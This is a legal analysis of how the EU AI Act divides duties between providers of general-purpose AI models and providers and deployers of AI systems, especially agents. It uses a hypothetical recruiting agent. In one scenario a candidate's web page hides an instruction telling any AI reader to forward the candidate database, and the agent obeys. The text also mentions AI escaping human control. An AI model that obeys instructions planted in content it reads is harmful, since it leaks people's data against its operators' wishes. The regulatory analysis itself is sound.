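# Model duties and system duties for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act

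## Two sets of rules for one AI product

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main parts take effect in stages that run to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and, among other changes, postponed the duties for high-risk uses. Article 2, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in its amended form, covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever it is based.

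Most of the Act is about AI systems, meaning working products such as a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter is about general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks inside many of those products. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

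The split emerged during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, sorted AI into "unacceptable", "high" and "limited" risk. A model that can draft a poem, screen a CV or write software does not fit this scheme, because the risk depends on how people use it. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, legislators could not put general-purpose AI into a single risk category, so they wrote a new chapter for the models.

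That chapter, Chapter V, requires every company that provides a general-purpose model to document it for the authorities and for the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Companies with the most capable models have further duties. The Act calls the danger these models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the Union market or on society, and can spread at scale as other companies build on the model. Article 55 requires the provider of a model in this class under Article 51 (a systemic-risk model) to evaluate it and reduce those risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation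 of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

Chapter III contains the rules for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which range from education and employment to the administration of justice. According to the Digital Omnibus, the Chapter III requirements address problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack by third parties.

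A model falls under Chapter V because of what it can do, regardless of what its provider intended. A system, by contrast, generally falls under Chapter III because of its "intended purpose", which the Act bases on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents.

Two shorter sets of rules also apply to systems. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Article 50 requires, among other things, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and that certain AI-generated content be labelled. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, reproduced in lcbackerblog (2025), state that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

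### From a model to an agent

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

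Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, explains how models and systems relate. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of a system but is not a system on its own. It becomes one when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A chat assistant is therefore a model plus at least a window to type in. If the resulting system can itself serve many purposes, it is a "general-purpose AI system". Although the name may suggest otherwise, Chapter V does not regulate it, as IAPP points out, because it is a system rather than a model.

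An agent is a system with more components. In a hypothetical case, Company A has developed a systemic-risk model. It sells the model to other firms and also sells its own recruiting agent. Company B sells a rival recruiting agent. B has no model, so it rents A's and connects it to an e-mail account, a web browser and a database of candidates. Employer C buys one of the two agents to help it hire.

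Suppose C has chosen B's product, and a recruiter at C types a request to find five welders near Lyon and invite them to interview. B's software passes this request to the model, together with standing instructions that B wrote and a list of the tools the model may use. The model can only produce text, so it returns a short, formatted request, say for a database search on "welder" and "Lyon". B's software runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. The model may then request a candidate's personal website, and B's software fetches the page and adds it too. This cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the model has written five invitations and B's software has sent them. The model does not by itself retain anything from one job to the next, so B's software also keeps notes on past searches, called the agent's memory, and supplies them when they look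 relevant.

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold. It consists of the instructions, the memory, the tools and the loop. In this example, B built all of it. B chose the mailbox and the database, and decided how long the loop may run and whether a person must approve an e-mail before it goes out. B could change any of these without altering A's model.

The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes one as something that takes in information from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment, and it treats the Act's existing definitions as sufficient. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and it usually has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system too, so both sets of rules can apply to the same product. The document adds that a model's autonomy or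 tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model, and describes the thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Lawyers still disagree about where the model ends and the system begins.

### Who is who

A company's duties depend on its role, and one company can have several roles. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not customers pay. A firm that builds an AI system for its own use can also be a provider. This report uses "model provider" and "system provider" to distinguish the two.

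A system provider that integrates a model is a "downstream provider". The definition expressly includes a company that integrates its own model, so A is a downstream provider when it sells its recruiting agent, even though it is not a customer further along the supply chain, as B is.

A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. C is a deployer. A welder who asks a chatbot to polish their own CV is not, because that use is personal. The candidates whom C's agent ranks are not deployers either, and the Act calls them "affected persons".

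| Company | What it does | Role | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develops and sells the model | Model provider | Chapter V, including Article 55 |
| A | Sells its own recruiting agent | System provider (downstream provider) | Chapter III, Articles 5 and 50 |
| B | Builds a rival agent on A's model | System provider (downstream provider) | Chapter III, Articles 5 and 50 |
| C | Uses one of the agents to hire | Deployer | Deployer duties in Chapter III, Articles 5 and 50 |

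Recruitment is a convenient example because there is little doubt about its classification. Annex III covers systems that a provider intends for the recruitment or selection of people. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked cases, includes several that resemble the agents of A and B. A tool that searches job boards and CV databases and draws up a shortlist is high-risk. So is one that ranks candidates, even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, because scheduling is a narrow procedural task. An agent that finds candidates, ranks them and then books the interviews would presumably be high-risk because of the first two steps.

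### What applies now

The model rules applied first. Article 113 made Chapter V applicable from 2 August 2025 but delayed the article on fines for model providers (reproduced in Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). If A had its model on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025).

For a year, model providers had duties that nobody could enforce against them. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It exercises this power through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and obtain access to a model to test it, and a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,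 according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On 24 August, the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

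The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A further exemption covers systems already on sale. If B puts its recruiting agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will bind B only if it makes "significant changes" to the design from that date on. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The "significant changes" test is easy to apply to a machine that stays the same after it leaves the factory, but harder to apply to an agent, because B would have to decide whether replacing A's model with next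 year's version counts as a significant change.

The shorter sets of rules are already in force. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 it has also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) lists AI agents alongside chatbots and avatars. If B's agent corresponds with candidates, they must be told that they are not writing to a human recruiter.

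In December 2026, therefore, A must already evaluate the model inside the recruiting agent for systemic risk, but B and C's high-risk duties do not begin for another year. Until then, B and C must still comply with the Act's bans and transparency rules, and with data protection law.

### Where the harm arises

Suppose B lets its agent read candidates' websites and send e-mail without anyone's approval. A candidate hides text in a web page instructing any AI that reads it to forward the candidate database to an outside address, and the agent does so. In a plain chat window, the same model could have read the same text, but it would have had no access to the database and no way to send e-mail. A's model had a weakness, which was that it followed instructions it found in a web page. This led to a breach because B gave the agent access to the database and let it send e-mail without approval.

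Or suppose B's agent works well enough as a drafting aid for recruiters who read every file, but C is short of staff and tells its recruiters to look only at the top five names. A slight bias in the ranking, which an attentive recruiter might have noticed, now decides who gets an interview, even though neither A nor B changed anything.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how the Act handles AI agents, argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is used in a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular environment. Its opening example is a small office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. The venture lost money, partly because Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A second attempt, with better models and better oversight tools, went much more smoothly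 in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is one anecdote with trivial stakes, but even the people who knew the model best could not tell from its success in their own offices how it would perform in a newsroom.

Testing the model is still useful. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, some protections work better in the model itself. For example, preventing it from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable when done once there than when every B adds its own filter. A also tends to have the expertise and the money, while B and C know what the agent is for and what it can access.

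A leak of one employer's database probably falls well short of the definition of a systemic risk. The same weakness in hundreds of agents running on A's model comes much closer, and Article 55 is meant to address that kind of risk. But the duty to evaluate the model falls on A, while the harm may depend on a mailbox that B connected or a shortcut that C took, and A may not know about either.

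## Where a model ends and a system begins

Recital 97 gives only one example, a user interface, of the components that turn a model into a system. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" and "AI system" but not "AI model", so it provides little basis for deciding whether a safety filter is part of a model.

Even the one example is hard to apply. The same recital, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists an application programming interface (API) among the ways to put a model on the market, along with libraries, downloads and physical copies. B's software uses the API to send text to A's model and receive text back. Apparently, adding a chat window for people turns the model into a system, but adding a connection for software does not. This distinction works as long as the API only passes text back and forth. It is harder to defend if A's API also searches the web before it replies.

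Whether the filter or the search tool counts as part of the model affects what A has to document, test and secure, and what B has to take care of in its own system. It rarely decides whether Article 55 binds A, because A provides a systemic-risk model either way.

### A line around the trained parameters

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to draw the boundary between the two by first collecting existing definitions. They searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 records and kept 37. They also searched more than 80 laws, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models.

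Most official definitions of "model" and "system" come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which drew on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a program's picture of how the world works. It predicts what an action would lead to, and another part of the program chooses the action. A modern language model makes the choice itself. The OECD broadened its use of the word to cover these models, and Sun and colleagues found several conflicting senses of "model" in a single OECD document from 2024. The OECD deliberately left legal responsibility out of its definitions. The EU then aligned the AI Act's definition of an AI system with the OECD's, although the Act assigns legal duties according to who provides a model and who provides a system.

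Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, often called weights) and its architecture (the exact specification of how to compute with them). A system consists of one or more models, an interface to some environment, and the configuration that connects the parts. One classifies a component by asking whether it is part of the system and whether it is made of trained parameters.

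| Component | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training sets them |
| Adapter, a small trained add-on that adjusts the model | Yes | It has trained parameters and does nothing alone |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | No | It is text |
| Temperature, which affects the choice of the next word | No | It is a setting |
| Database that the software searches for the model | No | It holds data, not parameters |
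| Input or output filter | Sometimes | Some filters are trained and some are fixed rules |
| An agent's memory store | No | It belongs to the surrounding system |

These definitions have no legal force, although Sun and colleagues suggest that the Commission could adopt them in its guidelines without amending the Act. They make most components easy to classify. Their weakness is that they depend on how a component was made, which may not match who controls it. If B trains an adapter on its own recruiting data, the adapter belongs to the model even though A has never seen it. The Commission would treat B as a model provider only if the modification were far larger.

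### The Commission's broad reading of "model"

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (C(2025) 5045 final), approved in draft on 18 July 2025, use "model" broadly to cover successive versions, but the Commission has not sorted components into model and system. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The provider therefore has to keep one set of documents up to date and assess systemic risk continuously.

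A release that A advertises as a new model may therefore legally be an old one, as the European Commission acknowledges in its published answers to companies' questions. If the release comes from the same pre-training run as a model that A had on the market before 2 August 2025, A may have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders may be unable to check whether a model is legally new, because that can depend on unpublished training details. The Commission says it chose this interpretation to give companies legal certainty while it remains hard to say which changes make a new model.

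The guidelines do not bind model providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so A would take a risk by relying on a narrower reading.

### What depends on the answer

B gives the model standing instructions, called a system prompt. If the prompt is part of the system, B is responsible for it. Once the high-risk rules apply, a big enough change to the prompt could count as a substantial modification of B's agent and require a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. If the prompt were part of the model, B would alter A's product every time it reworded an instruction, and A would have to consider systemic risk under every customer's wording.

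A Shanghai court faced a similar question in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers, who have appealed, argued that the ability to write explicit text came with the language model they had taken from another company. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at what the developers had added, including their changes to the system prompt. The case has no authority in Europe, but B could easily end up making the same defence.

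A filter may be a list of banned words, or a small trained network that classifies the model's answer as acceptable or blocked. Sun and colleagues count some trained filters as part of the model but elsewhere class output filters as system components, which is not quite consistent. Their treatment of combined parts suggests how to resolve this. They group trained parts into one model when the parts produce a single result together and cannot do so alone. A trained filter can usually classify a text without the main model, so it looks more like a second model in the same system. The second model would have no Chapter V duties of its own, since the Act covers models only if they are general-purpose, as the Austrian regulator RTR points out.

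Whether a filter counts as part of the model or part of the system often makes little practical difference to A. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that model providers can use to show compliance, lists input and output filtering among the possible safety measures. The European Commission accepts such measures as a way to reduce systemic risk, but not as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class. It is less clear whether A's security duty covers a separate filter, because Article 55 requires A to protect "the model and its physical infrastructure", and an attacker can switch off such a filter without touching the model's weights.

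Routers can make it unclear how many models a product contains. Some large networks contain many specialised parts, called experts, and a router that directs each piece of text to a few of them. Sun and colleagues treat the whole network as one model because the experts cannot work separately. A chat product might instead send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Each can answer without the other, so by the same test the product contains two models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs to the systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. If only the large model exceeds that threshold, Article 55 may not cover the small one, even though users see a single product. The Commission would probably not treat the two as separate if the small model were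 a compressed copy of the large one, since both would come from the same pre-training run.

Suppose A's API also runs web searches and executes code on A's servers. The search index contains data and the code runner is ordinary software, so neither is part of the model under the proposed definition. A remains a model provider, but it may also be providing a general-purpose AI system. In that case, the Commission expects A to cooperate with companies like B that build high-risk systems on top of it. B would need this cooperation because it cannot inspect or secure a tool that runs on A's machines. The definition alone does not determine whether A must evaluate the model with these tools switched on.

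The line is harder still to draw when a model has learned to work inside one particular scaffold. Suppose A trains its model for months inside A's own coding program, until the model performs far better there than anywhere else. The model is the resulting weights, without the program, although much of its skill shows only when the two are used together. The Commission already considers more than the weights for some purposes. A company that disputes its model's systemic-risk classification should report, among other things, "expected tool use", since this may affect the model's capabilities. Article 53 also requires A to give B, which runs the model in its own scaffold, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the model performs much worse in B's scaffold, B would presumably need to know.

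### A model inside its provider's own product

Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and then sells the system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market too. The European Commission gives a chatbot on a website and a mobile app in an app store as examples. So if A stopped renting out its model and sold only its recruiting agent, it would still have to follow the model rules, as well as whatever system rules apply to the agent. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also supervised certain systems that providers build on their own models.

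Without this rule, a lot would depend on labels, which companies use loosely. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7 in 2025. Google DeepMind still called its Gemini 3 Pro document a model card, although it covers safety filters in the product. Sun and colleagues conclude that a company whose product clearly contains a model has model duties, whatever else the product includes. They also support a proposal by Ze Shen Chin and Koen Holtman that each provider state in its documentation exactly where its model ends. This would help B understand what it is buying, but also give A some say over how much of its product the model rules cover.

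### Models that stay inside the company

The recital makes an exception for a model that its provider uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights. A company that used its own model to tidy up the minutes of staff meetings would probably qualify, but one that used it to decide which employees to dismiss would not, because that use affects the employees' rights.

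The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early set of questions and answers, adds that the exception does not cover systemic-risk models. That would rule A out entirely. The list of examples in the 2025 guidelines includes internal use that is essential to a service or affects people's rights, but does not mention systemic risk. In its later answers, the European Commission writes that internal use counts as placing on the market "at least if" it meets one of those two conditions, which is compatible with the stricter 2024 view.

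Two provisions of the Act can be read to exclude a systemic-risk model that never leaves the company. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place systems on the market *or put them into service*, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, replies with the own-product rule. A's engineers rarely work with a bare model. To let it help with AI research, they give it access to code, data and computers, and so build an AI system. When A puts that system into service for its staff, the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

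Pistillo prefers this argument to a broader one, under which "placing on the market" would include any use in a company's own business. That reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The narrower argument is still open to challenge because it relies on a recital, which can guide a court's reading of the Act but cannot create a duty by itself. A could also invoke the Act's exemption for models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

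The question matters most before a model is released. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public had access, and cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If the Act does not apply until release, a company could use its most capable model until then without any duties under Article 55.

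### When the model comes from another company

For B's agent, the European Commission treats A as responsible for the model and B as responsible for the system, so B does not have to evaluate the model for systemic risk. C, as an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the market, does not need to check whether the model complies.

The rules are more complicated when the model comes from outside the Union. Suppose Company D, in the United States, has never offered its model in the Union. B obtains it through an American office, builds it into an agent, and sells the agent in France. The Commission considers D's model to be on the Union market as soon as B's agent is. D then becomes a model provider with duties under Chapter V. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act.

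D can avoid this by excluding the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model there, including its integration into systems meant for the Union. If B sells its agent in France anyway, the Commission treats B as the provider of D's model.

B would then have to publish a summary of the training content, which D knows but B may not. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, B would also have to evaluate and secure a network that it did not train and may only have API access to. D has little reason to help, particularly if B is breaking D's terms of use. The rule ensures that some company is always responsible for the model, but it probably works mainly as a deterrent, because B could hardly fulfil the duties and would do better to choose another supplier.

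### What the Commission says about agents

The European Commission says that agents are "typically" both a model and a system, and it does not treat them as a separate legal category. It says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of software. It notes that some people use "agentic AI" only for arrangements of several agents, but that the relationship between the two terms is unsettled.

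Where both sets of rules apply, B may have to build safeguards into its agent to avoid the banned forms of manipulation, while A has to consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when managing systemic risk. The Commission has updated this answer to include the later dates for high-risk systems, but still calls its views "only preliminary". It has also sought outside technical help through a call for tenders, part of which covers evaluating the safety and security of agents.

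This settles how to classify B's agent as a whole, but not all of its parts. The prompt, the memory and the loop belong to B's system, but Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools are also part of the system. For example, B's agent might read a candidate's website and obey an instruction hidden there. The website is clearly part of the outside environment, but the browser that fetched it might be B's own software, a service B rents from another firm, or a feature of A's API. A, B and the other firm could each argue that somebody else was responsible for making the browser safe.

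## What Article 55 asks and how far its words reach

The first paragraph of Article 55 sets out four duties, in points (a) to (d). The amended text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows that the Digital Omnibus left them unchanged. All four fall on A, as the provider of a systemic-risk model, not on B or C. The article does not mention agents or the software around a model, so whether A must consider a browser or mailbox that B connected depends on a few words in each point.

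### The four points

Point (a) requires A to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The tools here are testing instruments, such as benchmark software, rather than anything an agent uses. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The words "the model" alone would presumably let A test only the bare model, but A must test "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", so a test that could not detect such a risk would fall short. And if other evaluators routinely give models a browser or a code runner, a test without them may no longer reflect the state of the art.

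Point (b) requires A to assess and reduce the systemic risks that its model might pose to the Union, along with the "sources" of those risks. It applies whether a risk comes from developing the model, placing it on the market, "or the use" of it. The point does not specify whose use, and A's staff, B's software and C's recruiters all use the model. A must also reduce the risks it finds, so a well-written assessment would not be enough.

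Under point (c), A must track and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as something that goes wrong with an AI *system*, so A cannot fulfil this duty by monitoring only the model. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, for example against theft of the model's weights, but this does not cover B's mailbox.

Points (a) and (d) are therefore mainly about the model, while point (c) extends to systems once something has gone wrong. Point (b) mostly determines how far A must look ahead to other companies' agents.

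### Which harms by agents are systemic

Points (a) and (b) of Article 55 cover only systemic risks, so the Article does not require A to assess every harm that might follow from the use of its model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) divides the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) into three conditions. The risk must be significant, specific to "high-impact capabilities" (those of the most advanced models), and able to spread at scale along the value chain, which here runs from A through B to C.

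A botched purchase does not meet these conditions. If B's agent pays for a year's subscription to the wrong job board, C loses some money and may get it back. The vending machine that gave away a PlayStation is a similar case.

For larger harms, it is unclear whether "a significant impact on the Union market" means only an economic impact. If it does, damage to privacy or democracy might not count unless it also disrupted trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider interpretation, partly because the definition itself includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The choice may matter less for recruiting agents, since a bias that shut people out of jobs in several countries would have an economic impact on the labour market.

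Agents can easily meet the condition about spreading. Hacker and colleagues contrast the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act deals with harms that spread among users, whereas the AI Act deals with harms that pass from a model into the products built on it. A weakness in A's model is present in every agent that runs on the model, but a mistake B makes in its own software affects only B's customers.

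The hardest condition is that the risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the present law requires a comparison of risk levels, in which a risk is systemic if it is significantly higher with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. Help with biological weapons would qualify if the newest models gave an attacker much more assistance than their predecessors did. A risk that is about equally high with old and new models would not qualify, however high it is. A narrower reading, which required the whole category of risk to be new, would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. A broader reading, which required only that the most advanced models have the capability in question, would include nearly every harm a language model can cause, because even writing text would count as such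 a capability.

Hacker and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the Act. They would define systemic risk by the harm alone and decide separately which companies should have Article 55 duties. They also point out that as newer models appear, an older one may no longer count among the most advanced, although the risks from using it have not changed. B could run the same agent on the same model for three years, and in that time the risk could stop counting as systemic under the Act.

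For agents, the comparison gives different results for different risks. To break into company networks on its own, an agent has to follow a plan over many steps and recover from its errors. Weaker models are worse at this, so the risk grows with capability. But a weaker model may be just as likely to obey an instruction hidden in a web page, because doing so takes no special skill. However, companies tend to give more access to a model they trust, so the same mistake by a more capable model may do more damage. It is debatable whether this extra damage is "specific to" the model's capabilities, because part of it comes from the access.

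| Harm involving an agent | Significant for the Union? | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Spreads along the value chain? | Systemic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It buys the wrong subscription | No | No | No | No |
| It leaks one employer's candidate database | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| One hidden instruction works on thousands of agents that use A's model | Possibly | Doubtful | Yes | Open to dispute |
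| Many recruiting agents share a bias that comes from A's model | Possibly | Doubtful | Yes | Open to dispute |
| Agents on A's model can break into company networks unaided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applicants' agents and employers' agents set off a spiral of applications and rejections | Possibly | Unclear | Unclear | Open to dispute |

Recital 110 complicates the case of the shared bias. Its examples of systemic risk, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), include the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", which hardly requires a highly advanced model. A company that used the comparison of risk levels to justify ignoring discrimination altogether would have to explain why this example does not undermine its argument.

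The spiral of applications is also difficult because every agent in it may be working as its designers intended. Hacker and colleagues list interactions between agents among the dangers that can destabilise institutions but fall outside the current definitions. Gardhouse and Oueslati note in *The EU AI Act is not ready for agents* that the Code of Practice acknowledges risks that emerge only between agents, but they find it unclear whether model providers bear any responsibility for those risks.

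### Tools as a reason to classify a model

A's model is in the systemic-risk class because its training exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

Most of these criteria describe the model itself or its market: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the types of input and output, and the number of users. Point (e) covers what the model can do, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. A model's weights have access to tools only once somebody connects them through other software, so point (e) allows a fact about that software to count towards classifying the model.

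The Commission's *General FAQ*, from late 2024, goes further. It attributes systemic risk mainly to the most advanced models, but adds that some less advanced models may also pose it "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

Suppose Company E trains a model well below the threshold and publishes the weights. Somebody else writes a scaffold that runs a hundred copies at once and has them check each other's work, and together the copies find security flaws as well as A's model does. The Commission could consider designating E's model. If it did designate the model, E would have the duties under Article 55, even though E did not write the scaffold and could not withdraw the weights from people who had already downloaded them.

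Hacker and colleagues argue that capability alone should not be enough to classify a model under either route. They say the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, so a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards could stay outside the class. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's refusal to count safeguards and with Article 51, under which a model qualifies if it meets *any* of the listed conditions.

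Designation is possible only for a general-purpose model. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine what this means for ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. They judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. The smallest version took about 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold, but Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. Even so, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language.

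A company could also build an agent in which A's language model operates a protein-design model as one of its tools. A has duties under Article 55, and the provider of the protein model probably does not. A's model might be harmless enough alone but more dangerous with this tool. Whether A has to check for this depends on how one reads Article 55.

### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, A must test the model as supplied and is responsible only for risks that come from the model's own capabilities. If A's API includes web search, A must test the model with search switched on. A does not have to consider what B connects later.

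On a broad reading, A must also consider how other companies will foreseeably use the model, including the kinds of agents they are likely to build. It must then reduce the systemic risks from those uses as far as it can. Foreseeability comes from Article 3(65), which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Even on this reading, A does not have to inspect B's product, which A may never have heard of.

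Few writers fully adopt either position. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal liability for the developers of advanced AI, is close to the narrow reading. It describes systemic risk as a matter of underlying capabilities that could have widespread effects "before any specific deployment". Gardhouse and colleagues are closer to the broad reading because they describe model providers as obliged to identify and reduce systemic risks from AI agents. The European Commission is also closer to the broad reading, as it expects these providers' risk management to cover the model's "agentic use".

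The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, launched in April 2026, is the first scholarly commentary to deal only with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Bastians and Nicolai wrote its entry on Article 55. The general editor, Christoph Winter, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". For each provision, contributors aim to present the strongest arguments on each side, and they say so when they favour one.

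The phrase "or the use" is the best textual argument for the broad reading. Adding even a chat window to a model makes a system, so almost everyone who uses a model does so through a system. If A could ignore systems, it would have little use left to assess.

A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the word "use" still has a purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen is using the model, and the risk comes from the information the model can provide. A can test for this without building an agent. The defender can also cite the words "specific to" in Article 3(65), because a danger that exists only when the model has access to a mailbox might be specific to that access rather than to the model.

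The Act does not define "sources", so the word could refer to things inside the model, such as dangerous knowledge in the training data, or to things outside it, such as access to a bank account. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, an article on systemic risk in the AI Act, Carey (2025) notes that the *Taxonomy* lists some fifty contributing factors, and that many of the systemic risks of these models arise from their interaction with society. A provider that looked only inside the model would probably miss those risks.

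The Act's division into model rules and system rules favours the narrow reading. If A had to deal with the risks of B's agent, both companies would be responsible for the same mailbox, and each might leave the work to the other. The *General FAQ* states that the rules on general-purpose models apply to "the model itself", whatever its ultimate use. This seems to support the narrow reading, but it may mean only that A has duties whether its customers build recruiting agents or translation tools. The FAQ also leaves open which measures belong at the model layer and which at the system layer.

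In April 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). Chapter V does not regulate such systems, so her remark also implies more responsibility for companies like B. But the comment was brief, and the AI Office was still assessing the risks when she made it.

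A strict division is a problem because the system rules leave a lot out. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. If B built a coding agent instead of a recruiting agent, B would probably have no risk-management duties under Chapter III, and on the narrow reading A would not have to consider that agent either. Carey calls this a "regulatory blind spot", in which the Act recognises systemic risk in the model but does not deal with it sufficiently in the systems where it materialises.

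Annex XIII is another problem for the narrow reading. If the Commission could place E's model in the systemic-risk class because of its tools, it would be odd for E to be allowed to test the model without them. One possible reply is that deciding who has a duty is different from deciding what it requires. And A's model entered the class because of its training computation, without any inquiry into tools. But Article 55 does not distinguish designated models from others, so E and A have the same duties.

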